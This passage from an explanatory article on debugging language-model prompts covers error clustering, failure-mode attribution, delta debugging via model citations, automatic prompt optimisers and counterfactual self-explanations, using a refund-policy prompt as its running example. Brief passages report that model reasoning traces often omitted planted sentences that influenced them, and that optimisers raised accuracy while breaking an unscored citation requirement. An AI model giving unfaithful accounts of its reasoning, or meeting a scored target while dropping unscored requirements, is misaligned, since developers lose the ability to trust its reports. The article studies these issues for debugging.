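Of the algorithms, only Domino was significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Three people described each group, and for 75% of the groups found by the algorithms, at least one description differed from the others. Even when a group looked coherent, with a description that fitted at least 15 of its 20 photographs, the description was correct only 60% of the time, about the same as overall.

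Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for errors, so they can pick out the few failures from a category that the model mostly handles well. At the shop, a program might find 20 wrong refunds, 15 of them for jackets, simply because the shop had a final sale on jackets. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the model has trouble with jackets. Looking at other jacket tickets, including those the model answered correctly, would show the mistake.

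### Changing the problems to test a cause

A group of errors is only a correlation. Yang (2026), in *TRUE*, goes a step further and changes the inputs. The part of TRUE that deals with many problems at once works as follows:

1. A language model sorts problems into groups that call for similar reasoning.
2. For each wrong answer, it compares the trace with a reference solution, finds where they diverge and describes the fault. Similar descriptions are merged, and five "failure modes" remain per group.
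3. The method adds failure modes to problems that the model solved and removes them from problems that it got wrong. If this changes the right answer, the method works out the new one.
4. It measures how often the model is right with different combinations of modes, then gives each mode a Shapley value.

The explanation is now in terms of kinds of difficulty instead of segments of a prompt. For the refund prompt, step 3 might change a ticket for an ordinary coat, which the model handled correctly, by marking the coat as final-sale. The right answer is then NO REFUND. If the model still answers REFUND, the developer knows that final-sale status makes the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

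Yang tested six groups of problems in mathematics, logic and code. The highest value was 0.37, for "area calculation" in a set of elementary mathematics problems. In problems about loops in code, the leading mode was "unconditional update" at 0.27, which Yang links to difficulty tracking values that change.

To check whether the results were stable, Yang repeated the process on samples of 5 to 40 problems. The modes were fairly consistent, with an average Jaccard similarity of at least 0.59 (two sets of five that share four modes would score 0.67). Their ranking was much less consistent. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.00 to 0.71, and was between 0.33 and 0.44 even with 40 problems. So a developer could trust the list of modes more than the ranking, though they would need the ranking to decide which mode to fix first.

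Some of the modes are also closer to topics than to causes. The label "area calculation", for example, doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong formula or multiplied incorrectly. The experiments stop at diagnosis and don't test whether changing the prompt would remove any of the modes.

### From the pattern to a single ticket

For the refund prompt, a report that 40 of 50 errors concern final-sale items points the developer to sentence B, the only one about those items. The loyalty trace had pointed to sentence C, and the Shapley values to A and C. The report also shows that the jacket error was not an isolated case.

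But the same 40 errors could arise in at least three ways:

- The model reads B correctly and lets A or C override it.
- The model misunderstands the term "final sale".
- The software doesn't tell the model which items are final-sale.

Each needs a different fix, but the pattern looks identical in all three cases.

The tickets the model got right can narrow this down. It refused refunds for 20 final-sale items, all delivered more than 30 days earlier to newer customers. Comparing these with the other 40 suggests that either a recent delivery or a long-standing customer is enough for the model to grant a refund. Deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time couldn't reveal this. The comparison works because the facts vary between tickets while the prompt stays the same.

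The global explanation still compares facts about customers, not sentences in the prompt. The model might favour long-standing customers even without sentence C. The explanation also doesn't give the developer a better wording for sentence B.

A ticket can also belong to the group but have failed for a different reason. Perhaps the model misread the delivery date on one of the 40. To explain that failure, the developer has to look at the ticket's trace or run attribution on it.

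### How averages hide opposite causes

Suppose the developer calculates Shapley values for each of the 40 wrong refunds and averages them. Assume A has an effect only when the item arrived within 30 days, and C only when the customer is long-standing.

| Wrong refunds | Number | Score of A | Score of C | Fixed by deleting A alone | Fixed by deleting C alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customer, within 30 days | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
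| Newer customer, within 30 days | 18 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Long-standing customer, after 30 days | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 18 | 10 |

Eighteen refunds depend entirely on sentence A and ten entirely on sentence C. The averages, which match neither these two groups nor the third, wrongly suggest that both sentences contribute to most of the errors, with A somewhat ahead.

Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If C made refunds more likely for long-standing customers and equally less likely for newer ones, its average over equal numbers of each would be 0, and it would look as irrelevant as "Thank you for shopping with us". Sovrano avoids this by averaging the scores' absolute values, then adding a term for how much they vary. This would show that C matters, but not that its effect can go in either direction.

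The remedy is to look at the groups before averaging. That requires knowing which groups to look at, and real tickets don't come with a table like the one above.

### Choosing what to fix first and catching regressions

These weaknesses matter less if the developer uses global explanations to decide where to look and other methods to diagnose the problem. If a global explanation shows that 40 of 50 wrong answers concern one topic, the developer can start there rather than risk spending a day on a miscounted date that affects a single customer.

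Sovrano reports a small test of a fix based on a global pattern. In an experiment with no planted rules, RuleSHAP found that Llama 3.1 8B wrote more subjectively about topics it rated as dense, uncommon and negative. Adding an instruction to be objective only for the 173 topics that fitted this rule cut their average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. This shows that developers can use a pattern to decide where to apply a fix, but not that the rule identified a cause, because the instruction would probably have made the model more objective about other topics too. The instruction also affected the length and readability of the text.

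Side effects are the other reason to look at many inputs. Suppose the developer rewords B very forcefully and runs the 1,000 tickets again:

| Tickets | Number | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-sale items | 60 | 40 | 4 |
| Discounted items that are not final-sale | 200 | 2 | 35 |
| Full-price items | 740 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 47 |

The model now answers the jacket ticket correctly, and overall accuracy has risen from 95.0% to 95.3%. A developer who checked only these two results would keep the new wording. But the breakdown by group shows that the model has started to refuse refunds on ordinary discounted goods. No trace or attribution score for the jacket ticket could have revealed this, because the new errors are in other tickets, which the model used to answer correctly.

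Running the prompt once on every ticket takes 1,000 model calls, compared with 80 for the repeated attribution runs on the jacket. It also requires knowing the right answers. A shop that has kept its employees' past decisions may already have most of them, but the developer of a new product would have to write them.

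## Testing an explanation by editing the prompt

Any explanation of the jacket refund, whether it comes from a trace, a set of scores or a pattern in 1,000 tickets, implies something about what the model would do with a different prompt. The developer can check:

1. Write down the edit that the explanation suggests and the result it predicts.
2. Run the old prompt and the edited one several times each on the case that failed.
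3. Run both on cases that the old prompt got right.
4. Compare the results with the prediction.

The old prompt needs rerunning too, because some failures disappear without any edit. If a prompt gives the wrong answer in half of its runs, a developer who tests a useless edit once has an even chance of getting the right answer. The chance of getting ten right answers in a row is only about one in a thousand. Rarer failures take more runs to rule out. If the old prompt fails one time in ten, a useless edit will still give ten right answers in a row 35% of the time, and it takes 29 in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

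### Repairing the refund prompt

The trace about loyalty indicated that sentence C was responsible, and the trace about the delivery date indicated sentence A. The Shapley values suggested that both mattered. These explanations predict different results when sentences are deleted from the prompt.

| Explanation | Delete A | Delete C | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30-day rule caused the refund | NO REFUND | REFUND | NO REFUND |
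| Loyalty caused the refund | REFUND | NO REFUND | NO REFUND |
| Either was enough | REFUND | REFUND | NO REFUND |
| What the model does | REFUND | REFUND | NO REFUND |

Only "either was enough" correctly predicts the result in every column. Deleting both sentences can't help the developer choose among the three explanations, because they all predict a right answer after that edit.

None of these deletions is a usable repair, so the developer rewords sentence B: "Final-sale items are not refundable, even within 30 days of delivery and even for long-standing customers." Suppose the model now answers NO REFUND for the jacket in all ten runs.

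We learn less about the cause from the successful repair than from the failed deletions. The new wording may have worked because it overrides A and C by name, or any longer sentence about final-sale goods might have had the same effect. A developer who only wants a working prompt doesn't need to know which, but still has to check the new prompt on other tickets.

| Ticket | Right answer | What a wrong answer would suggest |
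|---|---|---|
| Final-sale boots, newer customer, 10 days | NO REFUND | The repair works only for cases like the jacket |
| Final-sale coat, long-standing customer, 50 days | NO REFUND | Sentence C still overrides B |
| Discounted coat, not final-sale, 10 days | REFUND | The model takes any discount for a final sale |
| Full-price coat, 10 days | REFUND | The new wording has made the model stricter in general |

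If the third ticket fails, as many tickets about discounted goods did in the 1,000-ticket example, the developer can add to the prompt that ordinary discounts don't make an item final-sale. If the developer keeps adjusting the wording until these four tickets pass, the wording has been fitted to them, so the last check should use tickets the developer didn't use while rewording the prompt.

### Bisecting the sentences that the model cites

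When a prompt has hundreds of paragraphs, the developer needs a way to choose which sentences to test. Zhu, Mansur and colleagues (2026), in *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems*, use the model's trace to pick candidates and then run experiments on them. Delta debugging, a method developed for ordinary software about 25 years ago, compares passing and failing runs and repeatedly shrinks the input that causes a failure.

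In their version, a program first marks each sentence or paragraph of the input, including the data, by wrapping it in a short code. An added instruction tells the model to quote the segments it uses and give their codes. The program computes each code from the segment's text, so it can check a quotation by computing the code again.

In the paper's main example, a customer asks whether they must create a Lambda function (a small program that runs on AWS, Amazon's cloud service) from the same account that stores its container image. The right answer is no. The model answers yes, because one sentence of the documentation in its prompt is out of date. Its trace cites five segments, and the program bisects them:

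1. With all five citations, the answer is wrong.
2. With the first three, it is still wrong.
3. With the first two, it is right.
4. With the third alone, it is wrong.

The third segment is the outdated sentence. Because outputs vary, the program runs each trial *N* times and counts a set of segments as causing the failure only if more than *K* runs go wrong.

In these trials, the program leaves the prompt unchanged. It writes the beginning of the model's reply, containing only the chosen citations, and the model continues from there. The model can still read the segments that aren't cited, so the trials test the effect of citing fewer segments, which may differ from the effect of removing them from the prompt.

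Suppose the marked version of the refund prompt produces a trace citing A and C. If the program tries A alone and the model answers REFUND, the search stops without testing C. Bisection finds one set of segments that is enough to produce the failure, but there may be others. The search also never tests B unless the model cites it, even though B is the sentence that needs repair.

### Comparing the citations of good and bad runs

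When the same input sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, Zhu and colleagues use a different calculation, the suspiciousness score:

score(*s*) = (failing runs that cite *s* ÷ all failing runs) − (passing runs that cite *s* ÷ all passing runs)

A segment that appears only in failing runs can score as high as 1. A score near −1 means the model cites the segment when it succeeds but not when it fails.

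Negative scores could expose a neglected rule, which attribution has trouble doing. Suppose a less consistent model wrongly grants the jacket refund in 4 runs out of 10. It cites C in all four refunds and in one of the six refusals, so C scores 4/4 − 1/6 = 0.83. If it cites B in every refusal and in none of the refunds, B scores −1, and the developer can identify B as the neglected rule. The model in the running example answers REFUND every time, so there are no passing runs to compare and the score is undefined.

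If the developer doesn't know which runs are right, the program runs the input at least ten times and treats the most common answer as correct. This works for occasional errors but fails when the model makes the same error most of the time. One of the paper's own examples, which reuses the Lambda question, has this problem. Seven runs answer "yes" and three answer "no", and the scores treat the three as failures, even though the paper elsewhere gives "no" as the correct answer. A developer who followed those scores would investigate the segments behind the right answers.

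### Removing facts from a family tree

The method depends on the citations being faithful. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 11 models, including several versions of Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. They asked each model 12 questions about an invented family, such as who somebody's cousins are, ten times per question. The quotations nearly always matched the marked text in meaning. They then changed the family description and counted the correct answers.

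| What the model received | Right answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The full description | 72–100% |
| Everything except the cited segments | 0–23% |
| Only the cited segments | 100% |
| The cited segments and part of the rest | 78–100% |
| No description | 0% |

The experiment can't establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the traces authentically represent the models' reasoning. Nobody can work out who Jack's cousins are without knowing who his parents' siblings are, so any solver would fail without those facts, including one that had invented its trace. A program with the family tree could have picked out the same facts without examining the model.

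The results do show that the models relied on the prompt and that their citations covered the evidence needed for a correct answer. This is useful, but a developer also needs to know whether the model would cite a sentence that influenced it for no good reason. The hint experiments planted such sentences and the traces often omitted them, but the family-tree experiment didn't include any.

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score without the cited segments, 23%. It had found a longer chain of family relationships that led to the same answer. So even in this task, a citation sometimes included one sufficient set of facts and omitted another, as a trace citing only A would.

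In a further test, the researchers planted false facts in a description with 42 segments. The model cited 13 segments when it answered wrongly, and bisection reduced these to 7, including the false ones. Someone still has to check those 7 to find the false ones, because a wrong conclusion drawn from several facts also depends on the true ones.

### Account numbers with hyphens

Zhu and colleagues also used the method on a real system that AWS was still developing. The system checks whether staff have entered a contract's terms correctly into a database, and labels each term MATCH, DIFFERENCE or MISSING. During testing, it kept labelling account numbers DIFFERENCE when they were the same.

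The input had 502 marked paragraphs, and the model cited 21. Bisection reduced these to 3 in 28 runs: an instruction, a piece of the contract and the corresponding data. The instruction was that a 12-digit account ID "should strictly match", but the ID was written as 1111-2222-3333 in the contract and 111122223333 in the database. The developers changed the instruction to allow for hyphens and added examples, and the error went away.

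Most of the narrowing, from 502 paragraphs to 21, came from the model's citations rather than from experiments. This worked because the model had followed the faulty instruction. If the prompt had already contained a rule about hyphens that the model ignored, that rule would probably have been among the 481 paragraphs eliminated at the start.

A later fault resembles the one in the refund prompt. Spending commitments could appear both in a contract and in its amendments, and the instructions didn't make clear which took precedence. Ten runs on one input gave three different answers. Suspiciousness scores pointed to the instruction to look in either place and to a passage from the main contract. The developers added a rule that amendments take precedence.

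People wrote both of these fixes. The researchers also gave the results to Amazon Q Developer CLI, an AI coding tool, which wrote its own. For the account numbers, it received the full input, the three segments and the wrong output, and changed two lines, or 36 tokens out of 29,516. For the commitments, it proposed a precedence rule much like the developers'. Before that patch, the most common trace appeared in 6 of 10 runs. Afterwards, all 10 runs had the same trace and the right answer. If the patch had made no difference, all four runs that differed from the most common trace would have fallen among the first ten about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the ten runs after the patch used the same input as before, so they can't show whether the new rule affects other contracts.

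This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a single system, and the method's developers collected it while working at AWS. They had no comparison group debugging without the method, and they describe their evidence about how colleagues use it as anecdotal. For the hyphens, a comparison might have shown little advantage. A developer who saw matching account IDs labelled as different could have searched the instructions for "account ID" and might have found the sentence in a minute. The commitments problem would have been harder to debug without the method because the failure did not occur every time.

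### Letting a model criticise and rewrite the prompt

Amazon Q received a diagnosis and wrote a patch. Prompt optimisers go further and automate the whole cycle. A model reads some of the prompt's failures, writes a criticism and revises the prompt, and a program tests the revision and keeps it if it scores better. *GEPA* (2025) introduced an optimiser of this kind, which others now use as a standard comparison. In each round, GEPA:

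1. picks one of the prompts it has collected so far;
2. runs it on a small batch of examples and gathers written feedback as well as scores;
3. has a model reflect on the results and rewrite the prompt;
4. runs the new prompt on the batch to see whether it does better.

GEPA keeps prompts that do best on particular examples, not only the prompt with the best average. It could therefore keep a wording that handles final-sale goods well even if another wording handles more tickets overall.

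A prompt optimiser tests whether an edit improves the score, but not whether the criticism behind the edit is correct. Suppose the criticism is that the model is too generous to loyal customers, which is mistaken, and the revision adds a clear final-sale rule. If the new prompt scores better, the optimiser keeps it without testing any prediction that could refute the criticism.

### Whether the criticism has to be right

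Early prompt optimisers often seem to have revised prompts without identifying why they failed. For *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 revise prompts for two weaker models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. In one experiment with Llama 2, they replaced its real mistakes with fake ones by flipping its recorded answers. If GPT-4 had been finding the true causes of failures, the fake mistakes should have made its revisions worse. The prompts revised using fake mistakes did about as well as those revised using real ones on three of four tasks, and slightly worse on the fourth.

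From the second round on, more than half of GPT-4's criticisms repeated an earlier one about the same prompt. On a counting task, a frequent criticism was that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one, sometimes when the prompt already covered the point. That criticism made up 20% of the total for Llama 2's real mistakes and 12% for the fake ones.

Some of the criticisms still helped. When the researchers searched for better wordings of the prompts from the first two rounds of criticism, the results usually beat those from rewording the original prompts. So GPT-4 had added useful content but often worded it badly for the model that had to follow it. A developer who has correctly diagnosed the refund prompt could have the same trouble with sentence B, and should try several wordings before dropping the idea.

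Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. They told the optimiser that wrong answers were the correct ones. They found no significant loss of accuracy across 12 comparisons, although their tests could have missed a modest one. They think this is most likely because the revisions mainly gave general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep the answer within the length limit.

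Leaving out the correct answers altogether hurt performance on the logic puzzles. Wrong answers could still be harmless, because even a wrong answer shows the form that the answer should take. In an exploratory test, using wrong answers to choose between revised prompts also lowered accuracy on arithmetic. Correct answers may therefore matter more for selecting a revision than for writing it.

Newer results give more support to looking at failures. In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B revise its own prompts on five sets of questions, using different kinds of evidence.

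| What the model saw when revising | Average accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| (Original prompt) | 45.9% |
| Failures only | 53.9% |
| A balanced mix of failures and successes | 53.4% |
| No examples, but each revision had to pass a quick test on three | 50.4% |
| No examples and no quick test | 47.3% |

Revising prompts after seeing failures raised average accuracy by 3.5 points more than revising blind with a quick test. The whole advantage came from one set of mathematics problems, where accuracy was 67.7% with failures shown and 46.3% without. On the other four sets combined, blind revision did slightly better. Each figure comes from one optimisation run per set of questions, so small differences may not mean much.

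A prompt can improve without a correct diagnosis, though this depends on what is wrong. The optimiser can write general advice about format or method without knowing why any particular answer failed. But general advice doesn't contain the shop's final-sale rule. To add it, the optimiser would need tickets with the right answers or a written statement of the rule. It could then produce a good version of B without finding that A and C were each enough.

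*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) proposes a method for giving the reviser better evidence. The method finds a group of similar inputs with many errors, adds successes from the same group and asks a model how the errors differ from the successes. For the shop, this would automate comparing the 40 final-sale tickets that the model wrongly refunded with the 20 that it refused.

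### Gains from the form of the answer

Recent prompt optimisers have improved on their starting prompts, but not in every case. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) reports gains of up to 11 percentage points over the starting prompt for a faster optimiser related to GEPA. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), two of the optimisers failed to confirm that any new prompt was better and returned the original.

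A developer can sometimes tell from the new prompt why accuracy improved. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used GEPA to optimize a DeepSeek model's prompt for mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt included instructions to write only the final answer in a box, give exact values instead of decimals and use a set format for multiple-choice answers. Many of the answers originally marked wrong were probably correct but in the wrong format, so someone searching the traces for bad mathematics would have missed them.

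Edits that help on one kind of task may not help on another. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) uses the logs of three prompt optimisers to compare kinds of edit with changes in accuracy. In its main analysis, only 2 of 60 associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Both concerned sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of several words. On these tasks, adding redundant text was associated with a loss of about 6 points, and telling the model to monitor its own reasoning with a similar gain. The paper's broader claim that complicated instructions harm performance on mathematics rests on associations that were not significant after the correction.

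### What a better score can hide

An average can rise while individual cases get worse. On graduate-level science questions, Zhou and Cheng's failures-only revision corrected 26.4% of the answers that had been wrong but introduced errors in 19.6% of those that had been right. More answers had been right to begin with, so the revision corrected 14 answers and introduced 19 errors. Some of these changes would have happened without any edit, since another strategy that kept the original prompt scored 1.1 points above the original result on the same questions.

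Rewording can also make a prompt fragile. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) measures how often answers flip when someone paraphrases the prompt. Optimising for accuracy alone tended to leave these flips unaddressed, while optimising for both accuracy and stability also reduced them.

The obvious diagnosis of a new error may be wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested GEPA and two other optimisers on questions whose answers had to include valid citations. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but the rate of invalid citations also rose, by 11 to 42 points. The optimisers appeared to have sacrificed a requirement that nobody was scoring.

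Han and Kim then noticed that the optimised prompts made the model reason before answering, and their setup cut every response off at 200 tokens. Between 14% and 47% of responses ended before giving an answer. When they raised the limit, which was set in the code, to 1,024 tokens, those failures disappeared and the remaining loss was under 1 point. A developer who had accepted the first explanation might have added more instructions about citations, which would have made the prompt longer without fixing anything.

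### Asking the model what would change its answer

A developer can also ask the model what edit to the prompt would change its answer to NO REFUND. A changed input that would produce a different answer is called a counterfactual explanation. It is more useful for debugging than a general account of the model's reasons because the developer can test its prediction in one run.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested such predictions with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its own answer would change to a given target, and then answered the rewritten question in a fresh conversation. The rewritten question, called a counterfactual, counted as valid if the model gave the target answer.

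In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When it was asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

| Task | Valid in a fresh conversation | Valid in the same conversation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0–13% | 17–86% |
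| Whether a film review is positive | 42–99% | 32–100% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0–100% | 0–100% |

The ranges cover the seven models. The mathematics figures may be too low because the researchers asked for answers without working. Even so, the difference between the columns shows why developers should always test a proposed edit in a new conversation. If the earlier conversation is still in the context, the model can repeat the target it was given.

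A valid counterfactual may also change too much of the text to be useful. For film reviews, the successful rewrites differed from the originals by 42–80% on average, measured by the number of characters that would have to change. When so much of a review changes, the reversed verdict doesn't show which words mattered. The developer of the refund prompt would do better to ask for a change to one sentence. However, the study had models rewrite data rather than instructions, so its success rates may not apply to rewriting instructions.

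Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training models to describe themselves accurately. Training would add a term to the usual objective:

usual objective + λ × average consistency

In the simplest version, consistency is 0 when a description matches what the model does and −1 when it doesn't, and λ sets how much this counts. If a model claimed that it would refuse one request but not another, training could run both requests and penalise a false claim, which would make the edit-and-rerun test part of training. The proposal allows either the description or the behaviour to change so that they match, but a developer trying to explain an existing failure needs the description to change. Training also requires access to the weights, so most developers would have to wait for a provider to do it, and they would still need to run the edits themselves.
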